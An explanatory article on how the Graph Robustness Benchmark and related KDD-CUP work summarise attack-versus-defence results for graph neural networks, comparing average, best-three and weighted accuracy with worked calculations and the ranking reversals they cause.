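# Summarising Attack-versus-Defence Results: Average, Best-Three and Weighted Accuracy

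## What does an attack-versus-defence table show?

An attack-versus-defence table compares attacks on machine-learning models with defences against them. Each row is an attack, each column is a defended model, and each cell gives that model's accuracy under that attack. Some benchmarks reduce each row and column to a single score and publish a ranking, and the choice of score can change which defence comes first.

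An attack here is a deliberate change to a model's data that causes wrong answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs the model receives after training. Familiar examples of evasion involve images, such as altered stop signs that vision systems have classified as speed-limit signs. A defence is whatever the model's owner does to keep the answers right, such as filtering the inputs, changing the model's design or training it differently.

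Robust accuracy is the share of test items that a model still classifies correctly while under attack. Suppose a model labels 700 of 1,000 test items correctly, and 560 after an attacker alters the data. Its ordinary accuracy is 70% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 56%. A model has a separate robust accuracy for each attack. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack might do more damage.

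### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

The Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB), which a team centred on Tsinghua University published in 2021, is a useful example because its tables give three summary scores for each method. GRB tests graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as academic papers joined by citations or user accounts joined by friendships. Each node has features, a list of numbers describing it, and belongs to a class, such as a paper's field of research. A graph neural network predicts a node's class from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. A network with several layers also uses information from the neighbours' neighbours.

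Neighbours are often informative, since papers tend to cite work in their own field, but an attacker can also exploit them. In *TDGIA*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved that if a model's predictions depend on the links at all, and do not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed, someone can change a prediction just by adding nodes to the graph.

In GRB's injection attacks, the attacker creates new nodes, picks their features and links them to existing nodes, leaving the original data alone. Earlier attacks mostly edited links and features already in the graph, which Zou and colleagues considered unrealistic for many real systems. In a citation network, for example, an attacker can't easily change the citations of a published paper but could publish fake papers that cite real ones. The number of new nodes, the number of links each may have and the size of their features are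 all limited. The 2020 KDD-CUP, a data-mining contest that introduced this version of the problem, allowed at most 500 injected nodes in a citation network of more than 600,000.

Within such limits, the attacker looks for an altered graph G′ that minimises

|{i ∈ T : M(G′)ᵢ = yᵢ}|

Here T is the set of nodes under attack, M(G′)ᵢ is the class that model M predicts for node i, and yᵢ is the true class. The expression counts correct predictions. Dividing it by the number of nodes in T gives robust accuracy, which the attacker tries to lower and the defender tries to raise.

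THUDM (2021), the Tsinghua group that maintains GRB's code, illustrates the rest of the setting with a social network. The owner trains the model on trusted accounts, which the attacker cannot modify, and uses it to classify new users who were not in the training data. The attacker cannot easily break into someone's account but can open fake ones and connect them to real users. Neither side knows which method the other has chosen. Security researchers call this a black-box setting, in contrast to a white-box one, where the attacker knows the model fully.

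An attacker who cannot see the target needs something else to practise on. Most of GRB's injection attacks are therefore transfer attacks, which proceed in three steps:

1. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the data that is available.
2. The attacker works out which nodes to inject so as to do the most harm to the stand-in.
3. The attacker applies those injected nodes, unchanged, to the real target.

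An attack that works against one model often works against another, though this is not guaranteed. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes, so an input that crosses the boundary in one model may well cross it in another.

This setting also makes a large grid practical because the attacks come after training. The benchmark's operators can train each model once and test it against every attack, whereas poisoning would require them to retrain every model for every row. The drawback is that no attack in the grid exploits the particular weaknesses of the defence it faces, as an adaptive attack would.

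### Reading the grb-aminer table

GRB has five datasets. The smallest is a citation graph of 2,680 nodes, and the largest, grb-aminer, is a citation network with 659,574 nodes, 2,878,577 links and 18 classes. GRB's table for grb-aminer shows results for ten models against five injection attacks, plus a row with no attack. The ten are the best performers from a larger pool, so the table leaves out the weakest models.

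The attacks differ mainly in how much calculation goes into the injected nodes. RND injects nodes at random and needs no stand-in model. FGSM calculates how small changes in the injected nodes' features affect the stand-in's error (the gradient), then changes the features to increase that error. PGD repeats this over many steps, bringing the features back within the permitted range each time. SPEIT and TDGIA also rely on a stand-in. TDGIA, which Zou and colleagues proposed, also searches for the existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them most vulnerable and places the new nodes around them. Several of the researchers who developed TDGIA also worked on GRB.

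The first part of each model name gives the network's design, and the second part, if there is one, gives an added defence. GCN, GAT, GIN, TAGCN and SGCN are general-purpose designs that differ in how a node combines information from its neighbours. R-GCN's inventors meant it as a defence. It represents a node's features as probability distributions instead of fixed values and, as Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it, gives less weight to features with high variance.

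LN stands for layer normalisation, which puts the numbers attached to each node on a common scale. The GRB team applied it to the input features and after every layer except the last. It is meant to stop extreme values on an injected node from overwhelming its neighbours.

In adversarial training (AT), the defender attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answers anyway. For the injection setting, the GRB team did this by injecting nodes into the training graph. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data. On grb-aminer the drop was tiny, with GAT scoring 68.02% without an attack and GAT+AT scoring 67.93%. Under TDGIA, GAT scored 56.63% and GAT+AT scored 67.69%. That is a large gain, but TDGIA is the same general kind of attack that the defender trained against.

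Every pairing of model and attack has four results, one for each test set. To build the sets, GRB ranks nodes by degree (the number of links a node has), discards the top and bottom 5%, divides the rest into three equal bands and draws test nodes from each. The low-degree band supplies the "easy" set, followed by "medium" and "hard", and the "full" set combines all three. The labels describe how easy the nodes are to attack. Low-degree nodes are easier because a fake neighbour added to a node with two real ones makes up a third of its neighbours, while the same addition has little effect on a node with a hundred.

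In GRB's table, "hard" means hard for the attacker, not for the model, so accuracy is highest on the hard set. TDGIA cut plain GAT's accuracy from 59.88% to 42.40% on the easy set, but only from 75.76% to 75.03% on the hard set. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that attacks on high-degree nodes succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even against models with no defence.

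Here are four of the ten columns, with robust accuracy in per cent on the full test set:

| Attack | GAT+AT | R-GCN | GCN+LN | GAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TDGIA | 67.69 | 61.99 | 60.38 | 56.63 |
| SPEIT | 68.04 | 64.06 | 65.51 | 63.58 |
| RND | 67.72 | 64.45 | 66.17 | 66.23 |
| PGD | 68.01 | 65.05 | 66.22 | 66.14 |
| FGSM | 68.00 | 65.05 | 66.22 | 66.15 |
| No attack | 67.93 | 65.85 | 66.20 | 68.02 |

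A defender looks for high accuracy down a column, while an attacker looks for low accuracy along a row. The bottom row gives accuracy before any attack, and the other figures are easy to misread without it. For example, PGD lowered R-GCN's accuracy by less than one percentage point and GAT's by nearly two, but R-GCN still finished lower, at 65.05% compared with 66.14%, because it started lower.

The GRB team ran each attack ten times and printed an error bar beside each result. Most error bars are a few hundredths of a point, but a few are much larger. The 56.63% accuracy for GAT under TDGIA, for example, has an error bar of 6.75 points, which matters when comparing models with similar accuracy.

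All of these results date from 2021. Mujkanovic and colleagues have since tested seven popular graph defences, including R-GCN, with attacks designed for each one, and found that most were little or no better than an undefended network. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments under uniform conditions and concluded that earlier findings about graph attacks and defences often do not hold. They also note that GRB leaves out attacks on individually chosen nodes, poisoning, and any separate treatment of graphs in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Newer benchmarks also cover other kinds of model. For example, *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs whose nodes carry text, where large language models now compete with graph neural networks. GRB's numbers are still good evidence of how summary scores behave on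 real results, but they do not show which defence is best today.

### Why a leaderboard needs a summary score

With ten models, six rows and four test sets, the grb-aminer table has 240 accuracy figures before any averaging. Ranking two models is simple if one has the higher figure in every row, but often neither does. In the excerpt above, R-GCN beats GAT under TDGIA and SPEIT, and GAT beats R-GCN in the other four rows. To rank them, a leaderboard needs a summary score, which is a single number calculated from a model's whole column. Ranking attacks also requires a summary score, calculated along each row.

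GRB publishes three: a plain average, an average over the three strongest opponents, and a weighted average in which stronger opponents count for more. It orders its leaderboard by the weighted one. All three are reasonable things to calculate, but reasonable scores need not agree, as a small invented table shows:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack 1 | 80 | 66 |
| Attack 2 | 80 | 65 |
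| Attack 3 | 50 | 64 |
| Average accuracy | 70 | 65 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 50 | 64 |

Defence A wins by 5 points on average accuracy, but Defence B wins by 14 on worst-case accuracy, which is a defence's lowest result in the table. The two measures disagree because the average includes A's leads of 14 and 15 points under the first two attacks, while the worst case depends only on the third attack, where A is 14 points behind. An operator would get more correct answers from A if attackers chose among the three methods at random, but would be better off with B if attackers soon learned that the third attack works best on A.

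## How are the average, best-three and weighted scores calculated?

The average gives equal weight to every result in a defence's column or an attack's row. The best-three and weighted scores require sorting those results first, with the result against the strongest opponent at the top.

Call the sorted results s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Here n is the number of results, and s₁ is the accuracy recorded against the strongest opponent. The three scores are:

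- Average accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- Best-three score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3
- Weighted accuracy = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

In the third formula, wᵢ is the weight for position i in the list. The weights add up to 1 and get smaller towards the bottom. The formulas are the same for attacks and defences, but the sorting runs in opposite directions:

| | Scoring a defence | Scoring an attack |
|---|---|---|
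| Results used | one column | one row |
| Strongest opponent | the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy | the defence that keeps the highest accuracy |
| Sorting order | lowest accuracy first | highest accuracy first |
| GRB's name for the best-three score | Avg. 3-Min | Avg. 3-Max |
| Better score | higher | lower |

"Best three" refers to the three strongest opponents, not the method's own three best results. A defence's best-three score is therefore the average of its three worst results.

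GRB's scoring code has a working routine for attacks and a disabled draft for defences. The draft mistakenly keeps the attack routine's line for averaging the three highest accuracies, which for a defence would select the three weakest attacks. GRB's published table does not have this mistake.

### GRB's weights

The paper that introduced the benchmark, *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), sets the weights with a formula:

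wᵢ = (1/i²) / (1/1² + 1/2² + … + 1/n²)

The numerator is 1 for position 1, 1/4 for position 2, 1/9 for position 3, and so on. The denominator is the sum of these values, so the weights add up to 1. With six results, the sum is about 1.491 and the weights are roughly 0.67, 0.17, 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02.

The strongest opponent therefore counts four times as much as the second strongest and 36 times as much as the sixth. If a defence gains one point of accuracy under the strongest attack, and the order of its results stays the same, its weighted accuracy rises by 0.67 points. The same gain under the weakest attack adds 0.02 points.

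The strongest attack gets most of the weight however long the list is. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the first weight never falls below 6/π², or about 0.61. With a thousand attacks, the plain average would give each one a weight of 0.001, while GRB's formula would still give the strongest more than 60% of the total.

### One column worked in full

TAGCN+AT, one of the ten models in GRB's grb-aminer table, shows the calculation clearly because one attack hurts it far more than the others. These are its results on the full test set, sorted for scoring:

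| Position | Row | Accuracy (%) | Weight | Accuracy × weight |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | TDGIA | 57.24 | 0.6705 | 38.38 |
| 2 | SPEIT | 63.77 | 0.1676 | 10.69 |
| 3 | PGD | 66.32 | 0.0745 | 4.94 |
| 4 | FGSM | 66.34 | 0.0419 | 2.78 |
| 5 | RND | 66.42 | 0.0268 | 1.78 |
| 6 | No attack | 67.08 | 0.0186 | 1.25 |
| | Weighted accuracy | | | 59.82 |

The total matches the published weighted accuracy of 59.82%. The average of all six figures (64.53%) and the average of the lowest three (62.44%) also match GRB's table.

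The published figures can be reproduced only by counting the no-attack row as a sixth attack, even though GRB defines a defence's scores as averages over attacks and the table has only five. With those five alone, the weighted accuracy would be about 59.68% and the average 64.02%. Using six entries also reproduces the published weighted accuracy in each of the other nine columns to within about 0.01 percentage points.

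The no-attack row can also enter the best-three score. GAT+AT scored 67.93% with no attack, which is lower than its accuracy under PGD, FGSM or SPEIT. Its three lowest results are therefore those for TDGIA, RND and no attack. GRB published their average, 67.78%, as the accuracy against the three most effective attacks. With only real attacks, the average would be 67.80%. The difference is tiny here, but removing the row can matter more when two defences have similar scores.

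### One row worked in full

GRB scores an attack by applying the same steps to a row, sorted from highest accuracy to lowest. TDGIA's ten results on the full test set begin with 67.69% for GAT+AT, 63.62% for R-GCN+AT and 62.20% for SGCN+LN, and end with 56.63% for GAT. The row has no extra entry because each result belongs to a real model, but GRB counts models with no added defence, such as plain GAT, as "defences".

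TDGIA's average is 60.81%, which matches the published figure. Its three highest figures average 64.50%, compared with 64.52% in GRB. With ten entries, the first weight is 0.645 and the weighted accuracy is 65.73%, compared with 65.74% in GRB. These gaps probably come from the order of sorting and averaging. If GRB sorted the results within each of the ten runs and then averaged the ten scores, the top three defences could change from run to run, which would raise the 3-Max score slightly.

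GRB reports a 3-Max score of 64.52 ± 2.32 for TDGIA, and 2.32 is almost exactly the standard deviation of the three defences' accuracies. The no-attack row has a 3-Max error bar of 0.24, even though each result in that row has an error bar of zero. So the 3-Max error bar shows how far apart the three defences' accuracies are, not how much the score varies between runs.

### Where the scores came from

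All three of GRB's scores come from work on the 2020 KDD-CUP. THUDM's *GIAAD*, a dataset drawn from that contest, contains 28 of the best attacks and the 12 top defences. Most of the defences normalise the features, sample from a node's neighbours, or filter out suspicious nodes, such as those with more than 90 links.

The code released with the dataset reports each method's average over all opponents and its average over the three best. THUDM bases its evaluation on the best-three score, arguing that a good method should work against all sorts of opponents. This score stops an attack from scoring well by beating weak defences, but it is an odd measure of breadth because it leaves out nine of the 12 defences when scoring an attack and 25 of the 28 attacks when scoring a defence.

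In the paper that introduced TDGIA, Zou and colleagues reported all three scores for attacks. They relied mainly on weighted accuracy, which they credited to the KDD-CUP, to encourage attacks that transfer to many models, including the most robust ones. For the 12 contest defences, they used the weights 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The number of weights must match the number of defences, so for their experiments with seven defences they used 0.30, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03.

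They also used the seven-weight list in one KDD-CUP experiment that varied the number of injected nodes. The weighted scores from that experiment are therefore not directly comparable with those in the paper's main KDD-CUP table, which come from 12 defences and 12 weights.

The printed formula for the best-three score mistakenly divides the sum of the three results by n, the number of defences, instead of by 3. With 12 defences, this would give at most 25%, even if all three models scored 100%. The paper reports 64.49% for TDGIA, so the calculation must have used 3.

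GRB kept the idea of weighted accuracy, applied it to defences as well as attacks, and replaced the fixed lists with the 1/i² formula. This made the score usable for a table of any size. It also made it much steeper:

| Position | KDD-CUP, 12 entries | TDGIA paper, 7 entries | GRB, 12 entries | GRB, 6 entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
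| 3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 7 and below | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.05 | – |
| First three together | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The first three positions carry 54% of the weight in the KDD-CUP list and about 91% in GRB's scheme with six entries. The difference in list length explains little of this gap, since the first three positions would still carry 87% under GRB's formula with 12 entries.

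As a result, "weighted accuracy" means something different in each paper. Under the KDD-CUP weights, the score always lies between the average and the best-three score, or equals one of them. For example, TDGIA's results against the 12 contest defences were 55.00% on average, 60.49% weighted and 64.49% for the best three. Under GRB's weights, the score is often further from the average than the best-three score is. On the full test set, all ten defences in the grb-aminer table have a weighted accuracy below their 3-Min score. GRB's weighted accuracy is usually the closest of the three scores to the worst case, rather than a compromise between the other two.

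The choice of score also changes how much damage an attack seems to do. Without an attack, the 12 contest defences scored 65.54% on average, 68.57% weighted and 70.02% for the best three. TDGIA lowered the average by 10.54 points, the weighted accuracy by 8.08 and the best-three score by 5.53. Zou and colleagues used the 8.08-point drop as their main result. The defences are ranked again for each attack, so the best three under an attack may differ from the best three without one.

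### Averages over sorted values

All three scores are ordered weighted averages. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Ronald Yager on multicriteria decision-making, where someone has to combine several ratings of the same option into one. Emrouznejad and Marra, in *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014*, treat that paper as the first publication in the field, and Figuerola-Wischke, Merigó and colleagues, in *A Bibliometric Review of the Ordered Weighted Averaging Operator*, also credit Yager with proposing these averages. Fodor, Marichal and Roubens, in *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Arising from Multicriteria Decision Making Problems*, later worked out which mathematical properties define them.

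Unlike an ordinary weighted average, which gives each attack a fixed weight, an ordered weighted average assigns weights to positions in the sorted list. The same attack can therefore count heavily for one defence and hardly at all for another. In the grb-aminer table, SPEIT produces the second-lowest accuracy for nine of the ten models, so it carries 17% of the weight in their scores. For the remaining model, GAT+AT, it produces the highest accuracy of the six entries and carries only 2%.

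The scores use the same formula with different weights. Equal weights give the plain average. Weights of 1/3 on the first three positions and zero on the rest give the best-three score. Putting all the weight on the first position gives the defence's worst-case (minimum) accuracy. Any score that never gives a weaker attack more weight than a stronger one lies between this minimum and the plain average.

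GRB's documentation shows that its formula can move along this range. The weights are proportional to 1/iᵖ, where p is a number the user can set and 2 is the default. Raising p shifts weight towards the strongest opponent. For TAGCN+AT's six results, the effect is:

| p | Weight on the lowest result | Score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (plain average) | 0.17 | 64.53 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 62.16 |
| 2 (GRB's choice) | 0.67 | 59.82 |
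| 3 | 0.84 | 58.43 |
| Towards infinity (minimum) | 1.00 | 57.24 |

Setting p to 2 is a judgement about how much the strongest attack should matter, not a mathematical requirement. Changing p from 1 to 2 lowers TAGCN+AT's weighted score by more than two points, even though the model and the attacks stay the same. The code also offers equal weights and "arithmetic" weights, which change by the same amount from one position to the next.

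GRB's weighted accuracy can also be broken down into simpler averages. With six entries, it is equivalent to a blend of:

- 50% the lowest result
- 19% the average of the lowest two
- 10% the average of the lowest three, which is the best-three score
- 6% the average of the lowest four
- 4% the average of the lowest five
- 11% the average of all six

Half of a defence's weighted accuracy is therefore its worst-case accuracy.

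Because of this blend, a defence that is ahead of another on all six of these averages is also ahead under any weights that never increase down the list. A defence with the higher accuracy in every row always meets this condition. For example, GCN+LN beats GIN+LN in all six rows of the grb-aminer table on the full test set, so it leads on all three scores, by 1.47 points on average accuracy, 1.67 on the best-three score and 1.18 on weighted accuracy.

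## How do the three scores rank the same defences and attacks?

GAT+AT ranks first among GRB's ten models on all three scores for the full test set. Its average accuracy is 67.90%, its best-three score 67.78% and its weighted accuracy 67.74%. GAT+LN is second on average accuracy, with 65.45%.

GAT+AT would rank first under any weights that count strong attacks at least as heavily as weak ones, not just GRB's. Its lowest accuracy, 67.69% under TDGIA, is higher than any other model's average, and such weights can't raise a model's score above its plain average.

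Below first place, the order changes a good deal:

| Model | Rank by average accuracy | Rank by weighted accuracy | Places gained or lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAT+AT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GAT+LN | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| GCN+LN | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| SGCN+LN | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| R-GCN+AT | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| TAGCN+AT | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| GAT | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| R-GCN | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| GIN+LN | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| TAGCN+LN | 10 | 8 | +2 |

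Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The squares of the changes in the last column add up to 72, so for ten models the correlation is

1 − (6 × 72) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.56

GAT+AT ranks first on every score, which accounts for part of that agreement. Among the other nine models, the correlation is only 0.40. In 14 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, the model with the higher average accuracy has the lower weighted accuracy.

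The best-three score mostly agrees with weighted accuracy near the top. It also puts R-GCN+AT second and GAT+LN sixth, but R-GCN comes fifth instead of fourth. Six of the ten models show how the scores themselves move:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Best-three score (%) | Weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAT+AT | 67.90 | 67.78 | 67.74 |
| GCN+LN | 65.12 | 64.02 | 62.18 |
| TAGCN+AT | 64.53 | 62.44 | 59.82 |
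| GAT | 64.46 | 62.12 | 59.37 |
| R-GCN | 64.41 | 63.50 | 62.80 |
| GIN+LN | 63.65 | 62.35 | 61.00 |

GAT+AT loses less than 0.2 points between the first column and the last, while plain GAT loses more than five. Weighting therefore moves models with even results across the attacks up the ranking and models with one very bad result down.

### Layer normalisation or a purpose-built defence?

The change matters most for a practitioner deciding whether a purpose-built network such as R-GCN is worth using when a general technique such as layer normalisation is available.

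The three scores rank the same defences differently. On average accuracy, GAT+LN is second, GCN+LN is third, and R-GCN is eighth, one place below plain GAT, which has no defence. On weighted accuracy, R-GCN is fourth, ahead of the other three models. On the best-three score, GCN+LN ranks above R-GCN, which ranks above GAT+LN.

Comparing GCN+LN with R-GCN position by position shows where the reversal comes from. The two entries in a row do not always belong to the same attack:

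| Position | GCN+LN (%) | R-GCN (%) | GCN+LN's lead | Weight | Lead × weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.38 | 61.99 | −1.61 | 0.6705 | −1.08 |
| 2 | 65.51 | 64.06 | +1.45 | 0.1676 | +0.24 |
| 3 | 66.17 | 64.45 | +1.72 | 0.0745 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 66.20 | 65.05 | +1.15 | 0.0419 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 66.22 | 65.05 | +1.17 | 0.0268 | +0.03 |
| 6 | 66.22 | 65.85 | +0.37 | 0.0186 | +0.01 |
| Total | | | | | −0.62 |

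GCN+LN leads R-GCN at five of the six positions, and its average, which weights all six equally, is 0.71 points higher. On the best-three score, GCN+LN leads at two of the three positions and is 0.52 points ahead overall. On the weighted score, R-GCN is 0.62 points ahead, because GRB's weights make GCN+LN's 1.61-point deficit at the first position count for more than its five leads combined.

The result depends on how quickly the weights decrease. With weights proportional to 1/i instead of 1/i², GCN+LN would still lead by 0.11 points. The two models tie when the exponent is about 1.15. Someone who agrees that strong attacks should count for more could therefore rank either model first.

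GAT+LN shows the same pattern more strongly. Its six results average 65.45%, but its lowest three average less than R-GCN's 63.50%, so its highest three average more than 67.4%, compared with 65.32% for R-GCN. GAT+LN is thus at least two points better than R-GCN when conditions are easy, but under TDGIA its accuracy is below 60.4%, while R-GCN's is 61.99%. The plain average weights easy and hard conditions equally, and it counts the nearly identical FGSM and PGD results separately.

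Zou and colleagues also observed R-GCN's resistance to TDGIA in their experiments, and attributed it to the network's design. This gives some support to the finding that R-GCN holds up well under TDGIA, but none to the idea that R-GCN is better in general, because both results involve the same attack.

R-GCN ranks eighth on average accuracy partly because GRB counts the no-attack row as a sixth result. In that row, plain GAT scores 68.02% and R-GCN 65.85%. Over the five real attacks alone, R-GCN averages 64.12%, ahead of TAGCN+AT at 64.02% and GAT at 63.75%. With the extra row, GAT leads R-GCN by 0.05 points, which would be too little to rely on even without the 6.75-point error bar on GAT's result under TDGIA. GCN+LN stays ahead of R-GCN either way.

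The choice of score also affects how the two added defences compare. Adversarial training (AT) beats layer normalisation (LN) on all three scores for GAT, but not for TAGCN. TAGCN+AT ranks above TAGCN+LN on average accuracy (sixth against tenth) but just below it on weighted accuracy (ninth against eighth). The best model without adversarial training is GAT+LN by average accuracy and SGCN+LN by weighted accuracy.

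### One attack settles the weighted order

Sorting the ten models by their accuracy under TDGIA alone gives the same order as GRB's weighted accuracy, which also includes four other attacks and the no-attack row. GAT+AT leads with 67.69%, followed by R-GCN+AT (63.62%), SGCN+LN (62.20%), R-GCN (61.99%) and GCN+LN (60.38%). GAT+LN, GIN+LN and TAGCN+LN come next, and TAGCN+AT (57.24%) and GAT (56.63%) are last.

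The formula makes this likely but does not guarantee it. With six results, the lowest carries 67% of the weight and the other five share 33%. A model whose lowest result is one point behind another model's therefore needs a lead of about two points at every other position to catch up. GCN+LN's lowest result is 1.61 points behind R-GCN's, so it would need a lead of nearly 3.3 points at every other position, but its largest lead is 1.72.

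The models' accuracies under the weaker attacks are also too close together to produce such leads often. Under PGD, for example, GCN+LN, GAT and TAGCN+AT all fall between 66.1% and 66.4%, while under TDGIA they range from 56.6% to 60.4%. TDGIA has the largest weight and some of the widest gaps between models, so it would strongly influence the order even if the weights were closer to equal.

The weighted ranking here reflects only TDGIA, though a reader who sees five attacks in the table might assume it reflects all five. Ranking by TDGIA is still sensible if TDGIA is a fair stand-in for what a competent attacker would do.

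### What happens if someone averages the wrong three results?

A defence's best-three score depends on the three most damaging attacks, as Guan, Zou and Zhao specify for the KDD-CUP dataset. The disabled draft in GRB's code would instead average the defence's three highest results.

The mistake would greatly change the ranking. Plain GAT's three highest results are 68.02%, 66.23% and 66.15%, which average 66.80%. It would then rank third, behind GAT+AT and GAT+LN, although it is last of the ten on weighted accuracy. R-GCN's three highest results average 65.32%, so it would rank below plain GAT, TAGCN+AT (66.61%) and GCN+LN (66.21%).

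The highest of GAT's three results is its accuracy with no attack, and the other two come from attacks that barely reduce its accuracy. The miscalculated score would therefore mostly measure ordinary accuracy and reward a defence for withstanding the attacks that matter least.

### Reversals among the attacks

For attacks, a lower score is better. Zou and colleagues published all three scores for 28 attacks from the 2020 KDD-CUP, along with TDGIA and several baselines, each tested against the contest's 12 best defences. The weighted score uses the contest's weights, which are much flatter than GRB's.

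The table below shows a selection, in per cent. The names in lower case are contest submissions. The last column, worked out from the two averages, is the mean over the nine defences outside the top three:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Best-three score | Weighted accuracy | Other nine defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 65.54 | 70.02 | 68.57 | 64.0 |
| dafts | 63.91 | 68.50 | 67.02 | 62.4 |
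| speit | 61.97 | 69.49 | 67.32 | 59.5 |
| u1234 | 61.18 | 67.95 | 64.87 | 58.9 |
| ntt | 60.21 | 68.80 | 66.27 | 57.3 |
| simong | 60.02 | 68.59 | 66.29 | 57.2 |
| FGSM | 59.80 | 67.44 | 65.04 | 57.3 |
| TDGIA | 55.00 | 64.49 | 60.49 | 51.8 |

On average accuracy, simong is the strongest contest submission, ntt is second and u1234 is third. On weighted accuracy, u1234 is first by about 1.4 points, and ntt is ahead of simong by 0.02. As the last column shows, u1234 moves up because it lowers accuracy more against the three most robust defences, although ntt and simong leave accuracy more than 1.5 points lower than u1234 does against the other nine.

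FGSM, which in this experiment links its injected nodes to the targets at random, is a stronger attack than u1234 on average accuracy and on the best-three score, but u1234 is stronger on weighted accuracy by 0.17 points. The weighted score can lie between the other two and still rank the attacks differently from both, because it depends on the order of results that the other two treat alike. The most likely explanation is that u1234 does more damage to the defences just below the top three, where the contest's weights are still 0.10 or 0.08, while FGSM does more damage to the weakest defences, which have weights as low as 0.01.

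Across all 28 submissions, some attacks move much further:

- dafts is 18th on average accuracy, second on the best-three score and fourth on weighted accuracy.
- yama is 23rd, fourth and sixth.
- speit, which bears the name of the contest's winning team, is fifth, 27th and ninth.

The attack dafts lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points on the three best defences and 1.7 points on the other nine. The attack speit lowers it by only half a point on the top three but by about 4.6 points on the others. Which attack is better depends on whether the attacker expects to face a well-defended model.

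The ranks exaggerate some of these differences. On the best-three score, 20 of the 28 submissions lie between 69.26% and 69.49%, so speit, in 27th place, is only about a quarter of a point below the submission in eighth. The gap between speit and u1234 on the same score is larger, at 1.5 points.

Zou and colleagues' main comparison table lists u1234, ntt, simong, dafts and advers as the top five contest attacks, which they are on weighted accuracy. On average accuracy, deepb and speit would replace dafts and advers, and on the best-three score, yama would replace advers. Only u1234, ntt and simong are in the top five on all three scores.

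### How much better was TDGIA?

TDGIA beats every contest submission and every baseline on all three scores, so its first place is secure in that comparison. The size of its lead is another matter. Zou and colleagues report that TDGIA does more than twice the damage of the best contest attack, using the drop in weighted accuracy. The other scores give different ratios, partly because the best contest attack changes as well:

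| Score | Drop under TDGIA | Largest drop under a contest attack | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average accuracy | 10.54 | 5.52 (simong) | 1.9 |
| Weighted accuracy | 8.08 | 3.70 (u1234) | 2.2 |
| Best-three score | 5.53 | 2.07 (u1234) | 2.7 |

"More than double" is correct for two of the scores but slightly too high for the third. TDGIA's relative advantage is larger against the most robust defences, even though it lowers their accuracy less.

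They also tried seven stand-in models for TDGIA. GCN was the best and GraphSAGE, another general-purpose network, the worst on all three scores. The order of the other five depends on the score. APPNP, a network that spreads predictions across the graph over many steps, was second-best on average and weighted accuracy but fifth on the best-three score. All seven versions still beat all 28 contest submissions on every score.

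TDGIA's advantage over the baseline attacks is less secure when it is built on a poor stand-in model such as GraphSAGE. Zou and colleagues improved one baseline, FGSM, by giving it the same smoother optimisation that TDGIA uses. This version of FGSM leaves an average accuracy of 58.45%, compared with 59.35% for TDGIA built on GraphSAGE, so FGSM is the stronger attack on that score. TDGIA is stronger on the other two, with a best-three accuracy of 66.43% against 67.13% for FGSM and a weighted accuracy of 63.70% against 64.43%. A researcher choosing between the two attacks would first need to decide which defences matter.

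Similar reversals appear on a dataset of Reddit posts, where Zou and colleagues tested four attacks against seven defences. TDGIA is again first on all three scores. SPEIT is last on average accuracy (93.35%) and weighted accuracy (93.99%), but second on the best-three score (94.27%), ahead of FGSM (94.61%). SPEIT leaves all seven defences with fairly similar accuracy, whereas FGSM does more damage to the weaker ones.

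### Can random injection beat a calculated attack?

In GRB's own attack rankings, RND, which injects nodes at random, ranks slightly stronger than PGD by average accuracy and weighted accuracy, but not by the best-three score. Taken at face value, the first two scores suggest that PGD's many steps of calculation bring no benefit.

The individual results give a more modest picture. RND leaves lower accuracy than PGD on R-GCN (64.45% compared with 65.05%), GAT+AT (67.72% and 68.01%) and GCN+LN (66.17% and 66.22%). PGD leaves lower accuracy on plain GAT and TAGCN+AT, by about a tenth of a point each. Both attacks are weak against these models. Under either one, GCN+LN scores within 0.03 points of its accuracy with no attack. Their order is therefore weak evidence about the value of calculation, especially since TDGIA, which also relies on calculation, lowers GCN+LN's accuracy by almost six points.

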